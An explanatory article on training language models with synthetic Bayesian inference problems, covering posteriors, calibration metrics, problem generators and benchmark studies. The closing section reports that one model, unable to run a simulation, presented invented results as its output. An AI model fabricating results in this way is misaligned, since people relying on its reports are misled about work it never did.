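# Training Language Models on Synthetic Inference Problems with Known Posteriors

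## Posteriors, outcomes and calibration

Synthetic inference problems with known posteriors are computer-generated puzzles about uncertain facts, built so that a program can compute the right probability of each answer. Researchers use them to train language models to reason under uncertainty and state reliable probabilities. When a model gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning an election, its trainers later learn who won, but not whether 70% was the right probability. In a synthetic problem, the trainers write the process that generates the facts, so they can compute the right probability and train the model on it directly.

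A generative model fully describes such a process, including how the hidden facts arise, with what probabilities, and how observations follow from them. Given a generative model and some observations, Bayes' rule gives the posterior, which is the probability of each possible answer.

### One coin, three training signals

Suppose someone draws a coin from a bag in which half the coins are fair and half land heads 80% of the time. The coin lands heads three times in a row. A fair coin does this with probability 0.5³ = 0.125 and a biased one with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. Bayes' rule weights each figure by the share of such coins in the bag and divides by the total:

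P(biased | three heads) = (0.5 × 0.512) / (0.5 × 0.512 + 0.5 × 0.125) = 0.804

The probability that the next flip is heads is an average over the two coins, weighted by the posterior:

P(next is heads | three heads) = 0.804 × 0.8 + 0.196 × 0.5 = 0.741

The answer is correct given what the problem says about the bag. If only one coin in ten were biased, the answer after the same three heads would be 0.594. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that every probability, even the odds on casino dice, similarly depends on a simplified description of the situation and a rule that turns the description into a prediction. In a generated problem, the trainers at least know the complete description, because they wrote it.

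A trainer can grade a language model on this problem in three ways. The posterior target is the computed probability of heads, 0.741, and a model that states 0.74 gets nearly full marks whatever the next flip is. The outcome target is the next flip, recorded as 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The oracle label is the identity of the coin, which the generating program records. Three heads are not enough to identify the coin, since about one run in five that starts with them comes from a fair coin. A trainer who marks "biased" right or wrong against the oracle label teaches the model to name the likelier coin, with no penalty for sounding certain. If the trainer instead asks for the probability that the coin is biased and scores it suitably, the label works like any other 0-or-1 outcome, and the best answer is 0.804.

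People who train forecasting models must choose between the computed probability and the outcome as the target. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, gives the example of forecasting whether a die will show a six, where the target can be 1/6 or the result of one roll. If the target is the result, a single training step may give the highest reward to a forecast of 100%, and no roll gives the maximum reward to the correct forecast of 1/6. Levy adds that for most real events nobody can know the underlying probability, so trainers must approximate it or use the outcome. Outcomes still favor the correct probability on average, but each example is noisier.

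### Scoring a stated probability

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other figure. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, state the condition for a classifier that outputs an answer Ŷ and a confidence P̂, where Y is the true answer:

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

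Of 100 answers given with confidence 0.8, then, 80 should be correct. A finite test set can only approximate this condition, so evaluators sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare averages. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the weighted mean of the gaps:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is the set of predictions in bin m, n is the total number of predictions, acc is the share of a bin's predictions that came true and conf is their average stated probability. A forecaster who watches three flips of each coin from the bag might state a 0.9 probability of heads on the next flip after seeing three heads, and the correct probability after every other result. Three heads occur in about 32% of runs, and the next flip is then heads 74% of the time, so the ECE is 0.32 × (0.9 − 0.74), or about 0.05.

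Two other measures score each prediction separately. The Brier score is the squared distance between the stated probability q and the outcome y, and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Averaged over n predictions:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (qᵢ − yᵢ)²

NLL = −(1/n) Σᵢ log qᵢ(yᵢ)

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the NLL. They differ most in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, but an infinite NLL. Levy had to cap the penalty at 5 when training on a logarithmic score.

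Both are proper scoring rules. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give the general definition. Let S(P, Q) be the expected penalty of a forecaster who states the distribution P when the outcome really follows Q. The rule is proper if

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for all P and Q,

and strictly proper if equality holds only when P = Q. Honesty is then the best policy. For the Brier score a line of algebra shows why. If the true probability is p, the expected penalty for stating q is

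p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term does not depend on q, and the first is zero only at q = p. After three heads, the average penalty is 0.192 for stating 0.741, 0.250 for stating 0.5 and 0.259 for stating 1. Under the absolute error |q − y|, by contrast, the forecaster does best by rounding 0.741 up to 1.

Calibration alone is a weak requirement. Over all coins in the bag, 65% of flips land heads, so a forecaster who ignores the three observed flips and always states 0.65 is perfectly calibrated. The Bayesian forecaster is also calibrated, but its forecasts range from 0.52 after three tails to 0.74 after three heads. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model can similarly have a low ECE if it reports its average accuracy on every question, even though this gives no hint of which answers are wrong.

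A constant forecaster doesn't distinguish between cases, which matters to anyone who must act on its forecasts. In Höltgen's example, a person loses 1 unit by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 3 by getting caught in the rain without one, so they should take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds 25%. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. With a constant forecast of 30%, the person carries the umbrella every day and loses 0.7 on average. If a better forecast gives half the days a 10% chance of rain and the other half 50%, the average loss drops to 0.4, though both forecasts are calibrated.

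Proper scores reflect the difference because they reward discrimination as well as calibration. Waghmare and Ziegel write the expected score as miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty, where uncertainty is the score of the constant base-rate forecast. In the coin example, the constant forecaster has a Brier score of 0.2275 and the Bayesian one 0.2218. The gap is small because most of the penalty comes from the randomness of the flips. Even a forecaster who knew which coin was being flipped would score 0.205. A substantial improvement in reasoning can therefore produce only a small improvement in Brier score, which a noisy test can easily miss. With a computed posterior, evaluators can measure a forecast's distance from 0.741 directly, which avoids the noise from the flips.

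### What the uncertainty is about

Two sources of doubt go into the 0.741. One is chance in the flip, which remains even for someone who knows the coin. The other is ignorance of which coin it is. The usual names are aleatoric uncertainty for the first and epistemic uncertainty for the second, and the law of total variance separates them. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, apply it to uncertainty over a network's parameters. Here the unknown parameter is the coin's probability of heads, θ:

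total variance = E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ)

0.192 = 0.178 + 0.014

The expectation and the variance use the posterior weights 0.804 and 0.196. The second term, which comes from not knowing whether the coin is biased, is only about 7% of the total variance. With more flips, it would shrink towards zero, and the first term would approach 0.16 if the coin is biased or 0.25 if it is fair.

Several authors dispute the common textbook description of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data can remove. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that an observer who knew the physics of a coin toss in enough detail could predict the face better than chance. Whether the toss counts as chance or as ignorance therefore depends on the model used to analyze it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) objects that some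 ignorance survives any amount of the usual kind of data, but a single observation of another kind can remove it. If a silver coin and a copper coin both landed heads 80% of the time, for example, no number of reported flips would reveal which one was being flipped, but looking at it would. These disputes matter less for generated problems, where the generative model determines what is hidden and what is random, but they still apply to questions about the real world.

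A probability for an event also differs from confidence in an answer. A model asked for the chance of heads may answer "0.741" and report 99% confidence that its arithmetic is correct. The two coincide only if the question is "heads or tails?", because then the answer "heads" is correct exactly when the coin lands heads. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) collected both from models that forecast World Cup matches. Each model gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win, and separately an overall confidence between 0 and 1, which the researchers did not treat as the probability that the selected result was correct.

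Finlay and colleagues further divide confidence by when the model states it. Before the model starts reasoning, its stated confidence should match the share of its attempts at that question that succeed. After it writes an answer, its stated confidence should match the chance that that particular answer is correct.

A model's probabilities for its next word don't necessarily match the probability of the event it is asked about. In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) consider a coin biased towards heads. A model that imitates written text may say "heads" more often than the coin lands heads, because people write "heads" more often than "tails". A model trained to give the most accurate single guess should say "heads" every time, even though the coin sometimes lands tails. They conclude that the sound method is to have the model state the probability in its answer, unless someone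 trains a separate probability estimator. Much of the training on computed posteriors uses stated probabilities, though a trainer can also fit the model's probabilities over a fixed list of answers to the posterior.

### Two ways of training on a target

Language models first learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in large amounts of text. Supervised fine-tuning continues this training on chosen examples. The trainer supplies a prompt x and a desired response y, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make each token of that response more probable given what precedes it, by minimising

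−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

For the coin problem, the desired response could be the text "0.741", perhaps with the calculation written out. This loss treats digits as symbols, so it doesn't inherently penalize 0.141 more than 0.742. Alternatively, the trainer can ask for a single word and supply a target distribution of 0.741 on "heads" and 0.259 on "tails". If the model gives "heads" probability q, the loss is −0.741 log q − 0.259 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.741.

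Reinforcement learning needs no model response to copy. The model writes its own, a program computes a reward, and the optimiser makes well-rewarded responses more likely. With a posterior target the reward for stating q could be −(q − 0.741)², and with an outcome target −(q − y)². Because the reward applies to the final number, the model is free to find its own route there. A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each reward rᵢ with the rest of the group:

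advantageᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The group average replaces the second large network that PPO, an older algorithm, trains to estimate the expected reward.

Suppose the model answers the coin question four times, stating 0.50, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95. The comparison below uses the squared-error rewards above, before dividing by the standard deviation.

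| Stated probability of heads | Posterior target (0.741) | Outcome target, flip is heads | Outcome target, flip is tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.031 | −0.154 | +0.321 |
| 0.70 | +0.025 | +0.006 | +0.081 |
| 0.80 | +0.023 | +0.056 | −0.069 |
| 0.95 | −0.017 | +0.093 | −0.332 |

The posterior target always favours the two answers nearest the truth. The outcome target favours 0.95 most if the coin lands heads and 0.50 most if it lands tails, and both are poor answers. Weighting the two outcome columns by 0.741 and 0.259 and adding them gives the posterior column, up to rounding. Over many flips, both targets therefore train the model in the same direction, although dividing by the standard deviation disrupts this match and can make a model overconfident.

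In theory, the computed posterior is a cleaner training signal than the outcome. Whether training on it makes language models better at calibrated reasoning has to be tested, since a model might learn the answers to one family of puzzles and little else. It is harder to establish whether any gain extends to open-world questions, such as those about elections, illnesses or wars, for which no agreed generative model supplies the right probability. Before calculating anything, a forecaster of real events has to choose the kind of assumptions that the coin problem provides, such as how many coins in the bag are biased.

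## How problems with computable posteriors are built

A program builds a problem with a computable posterior by drawing hidden facts from a generative model, producing observations from them, putting the observations into a prompt and computing the answer. The problems differ in what the solver must infer and how much of the generative model the prompt contains.

### Four families of problem

The simplest problems use tables of past cases. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models between 50 and 300 rows of data, each with up to five yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no outcome, and asked for the probability that a new case is positive. That probability depends only on how many features are active, and it rises by a fixed amount with each one. The generator writes 50 rows for each possible count and sets the outcomes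 so that the share of positives equals the intended probability. If 37 of the 50 past cases with two active features were positive, the reference answer for a new case with two is 0.74. This is the rate the generator used, but a Bayesian who started with a uniform prior over rates would answer 38/52, or 0.731.

A second family of problems describes Bayesian networks in words. A Bayesian network is a generative model made of variables, arrows showing which variables directly influence others, and a table of probabilities for each variable given the variables that influence it. *Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2025) presents a library of problem generators that includes a task called bayesian_association. The generator for this task draws a random network, turns the tables into sentences about variables with names like X00, and adds an observation. The solver must give the distribution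 of another variable.

*QUITE* (Schrader, Lange and colleagues, 2024) uses published networks from fields such as medicine, car insurance and weather forecasting. Some of its questions run from cause to effect, as from rain to a wet lawn, and others from effect to cause. The hardest kind involves "explaining away": a wet lawn makes rain more likely, but learning that the sprinkler was on makes it less likely again. QUITE's questions require numerical answers, and its variables have about three values on average. Two earlier text datasets are simpler in different ways. CLADDER has yes-or-no questions about two-valued variables, and BLInD uses dummy events such as an "orange event". QUITE has only 577 questions, far fewer than a generator that keeps producing new networks could supply.

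The third family starts from a written scenario and uses a probabilistic program as the generative model, meaning ordinary code with random draws and a way to specify what the solver has observed. Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had a language model invent scenarios and write a program for each. A simple program about sport might draw Ana's and Ben's strengths from a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and let the stronger player win. If Ana wins, her expected strength is 55.6. A computer can estimate this by running the program many times, discarding the runs in which Ben wins, and averaging Ana's strength over the rest.

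In the fourth family, the solver infers a hidden preference from someone's choices. Suppose a traveler is equally likely to care mainly about price, mainly about speed, or equally about both. Offered a cheap, slow flight and a fast, expensive one, these three types pick the cheap flight with probability 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5. After two cheap choices, their weights are 0.9² = 0.81, 0.1² = 0.01 and 0.5² = 0.25. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the posterior, which puts a 76% probability on the traveler caring mainly about price. Averaging the three types' choice probabilities under this posterior gives an 80% probability that the next choice will be cheap. This family includes a flight-recommendation task that Zhang and colleagues contrast with their own.

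### Answering one query by enumeration

When there are few variables, a program can list every combination of hidden facts. In an example from Lacombe and colleagues (2025), with the variables renamed A, B and C, A is 0 with probability 0.7. If A is 0, then B is 0 with probability 0.34 and C is 0 with probability 0.08. If A is 1, those probabilities are 0.35 and 0.65. The solver learns that C is 0 and must give the distribution of A.

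Four combinations fit the observation, and the probability of each is a product of three numbers from the problem:

| A | B | Calculation | Probability with C = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 × 0.34 × 0.08 | 0.01904 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.7 × 0.66 × 0.08 | 0.03696 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 × 0.35 × 0.65 | 0.06825 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 × 0.65 × 0.65 | 0.12675 |

The four probabilities add up to 0.251, and the two rows with A = 0 contribute 0.056. The posterior probability that A is 0 is therefore 0.056/0.251 = 0.223, down from 0.7 before the observation. B makes no difference, because nobody observed it and it has no influence on C.

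The answer stored with this problem is 0.2267, not 0.2231. The generator probably computes the answer from unrounded probabilities, then rounds them to two decimals in the text. The text and the answer key therefore correspond to slightly different generative models, even in a problem this small.

In a companion task, bayesian_intervention, someone sets a variable instead of observing it. In the printed example, A influences B and B influences C. The solver knows that A is 1, so B is equally likely to be 0 or 1. C is 0 with probability 0.78 if B is 0, but only 0.01 if B is 1. Observing C = 0 would therefore raise the probability that B is 0 to 0.987. If someone forces C to be 0, its value carries no information about B, so the solver deletes the arrow from B to C and the probability stays at 0.5.

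### When the list is too long

Each additional two-valued variable doubles the list. The HailFinder weather network has 56 variables, and if each had two values, the list would have 72 quadrillion entries. Exact algorithms can often avoid the full list by summing out one variable at a time, and Sun and colleagues computed exact answers from HailFinder. Schrader and colleagues cut their largest networks into pieces, so the networks in QUITE average about six variables.

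These methods are limited because probabilistic inference is intractable in the general case, as Wong, Collins and colleagues note in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025). Continuous quantities such as strengths require integrals, which often have no closed form. Some problems also have infinitely many hypotheses. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026), for instance, infers an unknown computer program and approximates the posterior with a weighted set of programs sampled from a language model.

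The simplest approximation is rejection sampling, the method used above for Ana's strength. The computer runs the generative model forward and keeps only the runs that match the observations. In the network example, about one run in four gives C = 0, and A is 0 in about 22% of those. If N runs survive, the standard error of an estimated probability p is

√(p(1 − p) / N)

With 1,000 surviving runs, the estimate of 0.223 has a standard error of 0.013, and halving the error takes four times as many runs. Rejection sampling becomes impractical when the observations are improbable. If a prompt gives the full ranking of ten players whose strengths come from the same distribution, only one run in 3.6 million will reproduce it.

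Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) wastes less work because it moves between sets of hidden facts that fit the observations. In a common version, the algorithm proposes a change and compares the joint probability of facts and observations before and after. It always accepts an increase, and it accepts a decrease with probability equal to the new value divided by the old. In the network example, it always accepts a move from A = 0 to A = 1, and it accepts a move back with probability 0.056/0.195 = 0.287. In the long run the chain spends 0.287/1.287 = 22.3% of its time at A = 0, which matches the exact posterior. Because the algorithm needs only ratios, it never has to add up the probabilities of all possible sets of facts. However, successive states resemble each other, so 1,000 steps give less information than 1,000 independent runs. A chain that gets stuck in one region can also produce an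 estimate that looks stable but is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues used both methods, so their posterior targets are estimates. The random part of the error matters little in training. An outcome target is in effect an estimate from a single surviving run, with an expected squared error of 0.173 in the network example, compared with 0.00017 for 1,000 runs. Trainers can use any number of runs in between. Zhang and colleagues also tried the option that takes the least computation, in which each training example reflects one draw from the program. A stuck chain is more harmful because its errors may all be in the same direction, in which case they don't average out.

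### Which generative model?

More computing power doesn't help with the central limit of these tasks. A posterior is exact only relative to a generative model, and a prompt that leaves the model open has several defensible answers. Suppose a clinic has records of 40 patients:

| Fever | Cough | Patients | Had the illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10 | 1 |
| Yes | No | 4 | 3 |
| No | Yes | 16 | 7 |
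| Yes | Yes | 10 | 9 |

Suppose a new patient has a fever but no cough. If every combination of symptoms has its own rate of illness, only four past patients are comparable. Three of them were ill, so the estimated probability of illness is 0.75. If only the number of symptoms matters, all 20 past patients with one symptom are comparable. Ten of them were ill, so the estimate is 0.50.

The records provide almost no evidence about which assumption is right. A Bayesian who starts with equal weight on the two assumptions, and treats every rate as equally likely beforehand, ends with almost exactly equal weight on them. Averaging over both assumptions gives a third defensible answer, 0.58.

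The tables that Sun and colleagues generated have this ambiguity, since the prompt omits the rule that only the number of active features matters. With five features, ten combinations have exactly two active, and they share 50 rows, so a solver who looks for exact matches will find about five rows. The researchers therefore rescored the models' answers with the exact-match frequency as the reference. They measured regret, which is how much worse a model's decisions are than the best possible ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Average regret fell by 18% with three features and by 25% with five. On the five-feature tables, regret for GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning effort fell from 0.021 to 0.000, so much of its apparent error came from a different interpretation of the problem. Llama 4 Scout's regret rose on the same tables.

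The ambiguity matters more in training than in testing, because a model trained on many such tables can improve its score by learning that only the count matters, without getting any better at inference. That rule would be wrong for a clinic where fever is a much stronger sign of illness than cough.

Written scenarios leave even more unspecified. In Wong and colleagues' system, a language model first fills in missing background, such as the assumption that stronger athletes tend to row faster, and then writes the program. Zhang and colleagues, who extended this approach, acknowledge that their training targets depend on how faithfully the programs capture the scenarios. Their programs gave posteriors similar to Wong and colleagues' on the same scenarios. This is some evidence against coding errors, but programs written in similar ways can share questionable assumptions.

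One version of QUITE replaces the percentages with words. Schrader and colleagues matched words to numbers using a survey of more than 100 people, so 10% can appear as "improbable" or "little chance". To imitate differences between speakers, they used the second-closest expression 10% of the time. The reference answer still comes from the original percentages, which a solver can't recover from the words, so it can only estimate the answer.

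Even unlimited data may not identify the statistical program that generated it, because different programs can produce indistinguishable data. *Symbolic PFNs (SPFNs)* makes this point in proposing to train language models to recover such programs from data that the programs generated.

### Varying the problems and holding some back

If all the problems look alike, a model can learn their surface features. Lacombe and colleagues control difficulty with a single number, which each generator converts into settings such as the number of variables. The generator randomly rounds settings that must be whole numbers, so a setting of 3.4 variables would give three variables in 60% of problems and four in the rest. *Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2026) describes a later version of the library that also varies how causes combine. Under a "noisy OR" rule, for example, each active cause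 has its own chance of triggering the effect. Two causes with chances of 0.8 and 0.5 together trigger it with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

Varying the wording can introduce errors. Schrader and colleagues generated sentences from templates and had a language model rewrite them in more natural English. After one author had corrected the results, two others checked 400 sentences and found 96.5% of the numerical ones and 94% of the verbal ones correct. Most of the numerical errors came from rounding a tiny probability to zero. This can change an answer completely, because no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero.

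The code can also be wrong. *Reasoning Core* (Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler, 2026), the library's most recent paper, audited two other collections of generated puzzles and confirmed serious defects in 13 of the 105 tasks in Reasoning Gym and in nine of SynLogic's generators. One SynLogic prompt describes only the size and material of some new objects, but the generator also assigns them colors and smells, and the question is about those. The correct answer is that they can't be determined, but the answer key contains a specific color or smell. In a probabilistic task, such a mistake would teach a model to be confident without evidence.

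The meaning of a good test score depends on how trainers divide the problems between training and testing. Sun and colleagues split 1,000 generated tables at random, with 700 for training, 100 for validation and 200 for testing. The test tables are new but follow the same rule as the training tables, so a model that has learned only that rule will do well on them. Schrader and colleagues kept all the pieces of each original network on the same side of the split. Zhang and colleagues held out whole "motifs", or patterns of evidence, such as a player who wins consistently but loses one match. *Symbolic PFNs (SPFNs)* suggests holding out families of models or ranges of parameters, for instance by training without very wide normal distributions and then testing on them.

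Held-out motifs are a harder test than held-out tables, but the test problems still resemble the training problems in some ways. Zhang and colleagues' scenarios all contain three or four conditions, use the same four kinds of question, and come from the same pipeline. A model could do well on new motifs and still struggle with problems that somebody else wrote.

### Scoring a returned distribution

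A reinforcement learning environment must turn the model's answer into a reward. When the answer is a single probability, Sun and colleagues use the squared-error reward from the coin example and add 1 so that it lies between 0 and 1.

For the network tasks in Reasoning Core, the model returns a probability for every value of the target variable. Lacombe and colleagues score this distribution with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the stated distribution Q and the posterior P with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

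JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(x) log(P(x)/M(x)) + ½ Σ Q(x) log(Q(x)/M(x))

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Unlike the NLL, it has an upper limit of log 2, or 0.693. In the network example, where the posterior probability of A = 0 is 0.223, an answer of 0.5 has a divergence of 0.042 and an answer of 0 has a divergence of 0.084.

Small flaws in the answer key also matter less with a graded score. If a solver correctly derives 0.2231 from the printed numbers but the key contains 0.2267, the divergence is only about 0.00001. The same answer would be marked wrong under the standard that Schrader and colleagues use for QUITE, which requires an answer to be within one part in 10,000 of the reference.

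The most recent release of Reasoning Core avoids the issue because it leaves out both posterior tasks, which are not among the 50 generators that Sileo and colleagues list. In two of the listed generators, the model must give the most probable outcome of an experiment or the most probable assignment of hidden facts. Computing the answer still takes probabilities, but the model never has to state one, so the reward can't train it to state them well.

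The choice of score also limits which targets trainers can use. With a computed posterior, they can use any measure of distance that is zero only at the right answer, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence. But that divergence is not a proper scoring rule when a single outcome replaces the posterior. In the network example, a model scored that way would do best by stating about 0.08 instead of 0.223. Squared error works with either target, so trainers can compare the two without changing the reward.

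## How Bayesian language models are without this training

A language model can give a wrong probability because it lacks a sensible prior (the probability before any evidence), updates a good prior incorrectly, or reports a number that doesn't match what it has worked out. Suppose a model gives a patient who tests positive for a rare disease a 90% chance of having it, when the right figure is 15%. The model may not have learned how rare the disease is, it may have left the rarity out of the calculation, or its training may have rewarded confident-sounding answers. Most tests of existing models measure all three together, so a poor score alone doesn't show what further training should fix.

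### Coin flips

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) read the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" directly from small open models. Before seeing any flips, every model favored heads across 50 phrasings of the question. The researchers then added a sentence giving the share of flips that land heads. Models without instruction tuning (further training to follow requests) mostly still gave heads a probability of about 60–80%, whatever the stated share. Instruction-tuned models did better, mainly when the stated share was 0% or 100%. Examples worked better than descriptions, and three flips in the prompt brought the forecasts much closer to the coin's true bias, though even 100 flips didn't close the gap. Gupta and colleagues conclude that most of the error comes from poor priors and little from faulty updating.

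Another of their experiments complicates this conclusion. They showed the models 100 flips, with a 75% chance of heads in the first half and 25% in the second, and looked for the updating rule that best fitted the models' forecasts. The rule keeps a count of heads and a count of tails, and multiplies both by a factor γ before adding each new flip. If γ is 1, all flips count equally, as they should for a coin whose bias never changes. If γ is less than 1, older flips count less, and the total count approaches 1/(1 − γ).

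| Model | Best-fit γ without instruction tuning | Flips remembered | Best-fit γ with instruction tuning | Flips remembered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 0.91 | 11.2 |

The instruction-tuned Gemma model puts 69% of the weight on the latest coin flip. A Bayesian who suspected that the coin's bias had changed, as it did here, would also favor recent flips, but this weighting would be a serious updating error if the bias were fixed. The experiment therefore can't distinguish bad updating from a different assumption about the coin.

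In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) kept the coin's bias fixed for 100 flips and tested seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The forecasts usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%. Some of the overshooting may come from how the researchers measured the forecasts. They used each model's next-word probabilities, which can be more extreme than its estimate of the bias, as Wagner and Abend's coin example shows.

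The same study found a gap between inferring a hidden fact and using it. Larger models were better at identifying which of four types of user had given a series of movie ratings, but they were not reliably better at predicting how that user would rate another movie.

### The martingale test

An earlier test avoids the need to know a model's prior. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, checked the martingale property, which requires the forecast for the next observation to equal the forecast for any later one:

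p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | z₁ … zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | z₁ … zₙ), for every k ≥ 1

A Bayesian must satisfy this whenever the order of the observations carries no information, as with repeated flips of one coin. The coin's unknown bias θ is the same for every future flip, so the forecast for each one is the same average of θ over the posterior.

In the bag of coins from the first section, the forecast for the fourth flip after three heads is 0.741. The forecast for the fifth flip rises to 0.760 if the fourth is heads and falls to 0.686 if it is tails. Before the fourth flip, the forecast for the fifth is therefore 0.741 × 0.760 + 0.259 × 0.686 = 0.741. A language model generates the fourth flip itself before it forecasts the fifth. If its forecasts drift on average as it generates more flips, it is treating the flips it made up as new evidence about the coin.

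Falck and colleagues gave models such as Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 50 coin flips and had them continue the sequence many times. Over 25 generated flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Over 100 flips, models left that range more often. All models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed a version with normally distributed numbers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed a version in words, which described whether patients had a symptom and a disease.

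The researchers concluded that these models do not learn from examples in a Bayesian way. They acknowledge, however, that long sequences are a harsh test. If a model had a 1% chance of going off track at each step, it would do so at least once in 22% of 25-flip sequences and 63% of 100-flip sequences. The test is lenient in another respect, because a forecaster who always says 50% passes it perfectly.

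Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to ordinary multiple-choice questions in *From Drift to Coherence*. When they had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question repeatedly, its average probabilities drifted for about five answers and then settled. Putting five independently sampled answers in the prompt removed most of the drift, so the violation seems mostly temporary for this kind of question.

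### Checking the update separately

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured prior, likelihood and posterior in separate runs of a model and checked whether they fit together. For two hypotheses c₁ and c₂ and evidence x, Bayes' rule requires

log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)] = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

The left side is the observed update and the right side is the expected one. In one item, the speaker's favorite author is either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is a remark that the speaker prefers to read social observers. The researchers measured the prior as the model's probability for each name without the remark, the posterior as its probability for each name after the remark, and the likelihood as its probability for the remark after each name.

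The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between expected and observed updates. It was measured over 6,460 combinations of hypotheses, evidence and context, for models from five families with up to 15 billion parameters and no instruction tuning. The coefficient generally increased with model size, from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 to 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5.

Correlation doesn't measure the size of the updates, so a model that always updated half as much as it should would still have a correlation of 1. Every model updated too little. For Llama 3.1 8B, the observed update rose by only 0.46 for each unit of expected update. In the coin problem, three heads should raise the probability that the coin is biased from 50% to 80%, but at Llama's rate they would raise it only to about 66%.

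Because the calculation subtracts the prior, a strange prior doesn't count against the model, and the result is fairly direct evidence about updating. The likelihoods are less reliable, because a model's probability for a sentence depends on its wording as well as its meaning. This noise makes updates look too small. Imran and colleagues suspect that the low probability of the evidence sentences is part of the explanation.

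Asking chat models to state probabilities creates a different problem, because their answers can be consistent with Bayes' rule without showing much skill. In one experiment in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), 99% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios were infinite because it gave the evidence zero probability under one of the hypotheses. Bayes' rule then makes the other hypothesis certain whatever the prior, so consistency is easy to achieve.

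Consistency does not guarantee good answers either. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* that some ways of eliciting updates produced nearly Bayesian ones, but that less Bayesian updates often led to better performance on the task. They infer that the models' own probabilities describe the world badly, in which case applying Bayes' rule exactly carries the errors into the answer.

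### Newer models, reasoning and code

Most of these results come from small or old models that answered without reasoning first. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested more recent ones on problems that supply the prior. A program invents a world with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, and the prompt gives every probability needed to identify a protein. After each experiment, the model states a probability for each class. The researchers compare its answer Q with the exact posterior P using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

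KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

This is zero for a perfect answer and very large if the model nearly rules out a class that is still plausible.

All five open models, including versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, did badly without reasoning. By the end, they gave the true class over 30 percentage points less probability than a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. The newer models often identified the likeliest class but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning, the divergence from the known posterior fell almost to zero, and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian program. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes.

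A harder version has no exact formula for the posterior. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation, but it had no way to run one and reported invented results. When the researchers let it run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the right posterior. Updating is thus largely solved for a model that can reason and run code when the prompt specifies the generative model. Even frontier models make errors on tables of past cases, which don't specify the generative model.

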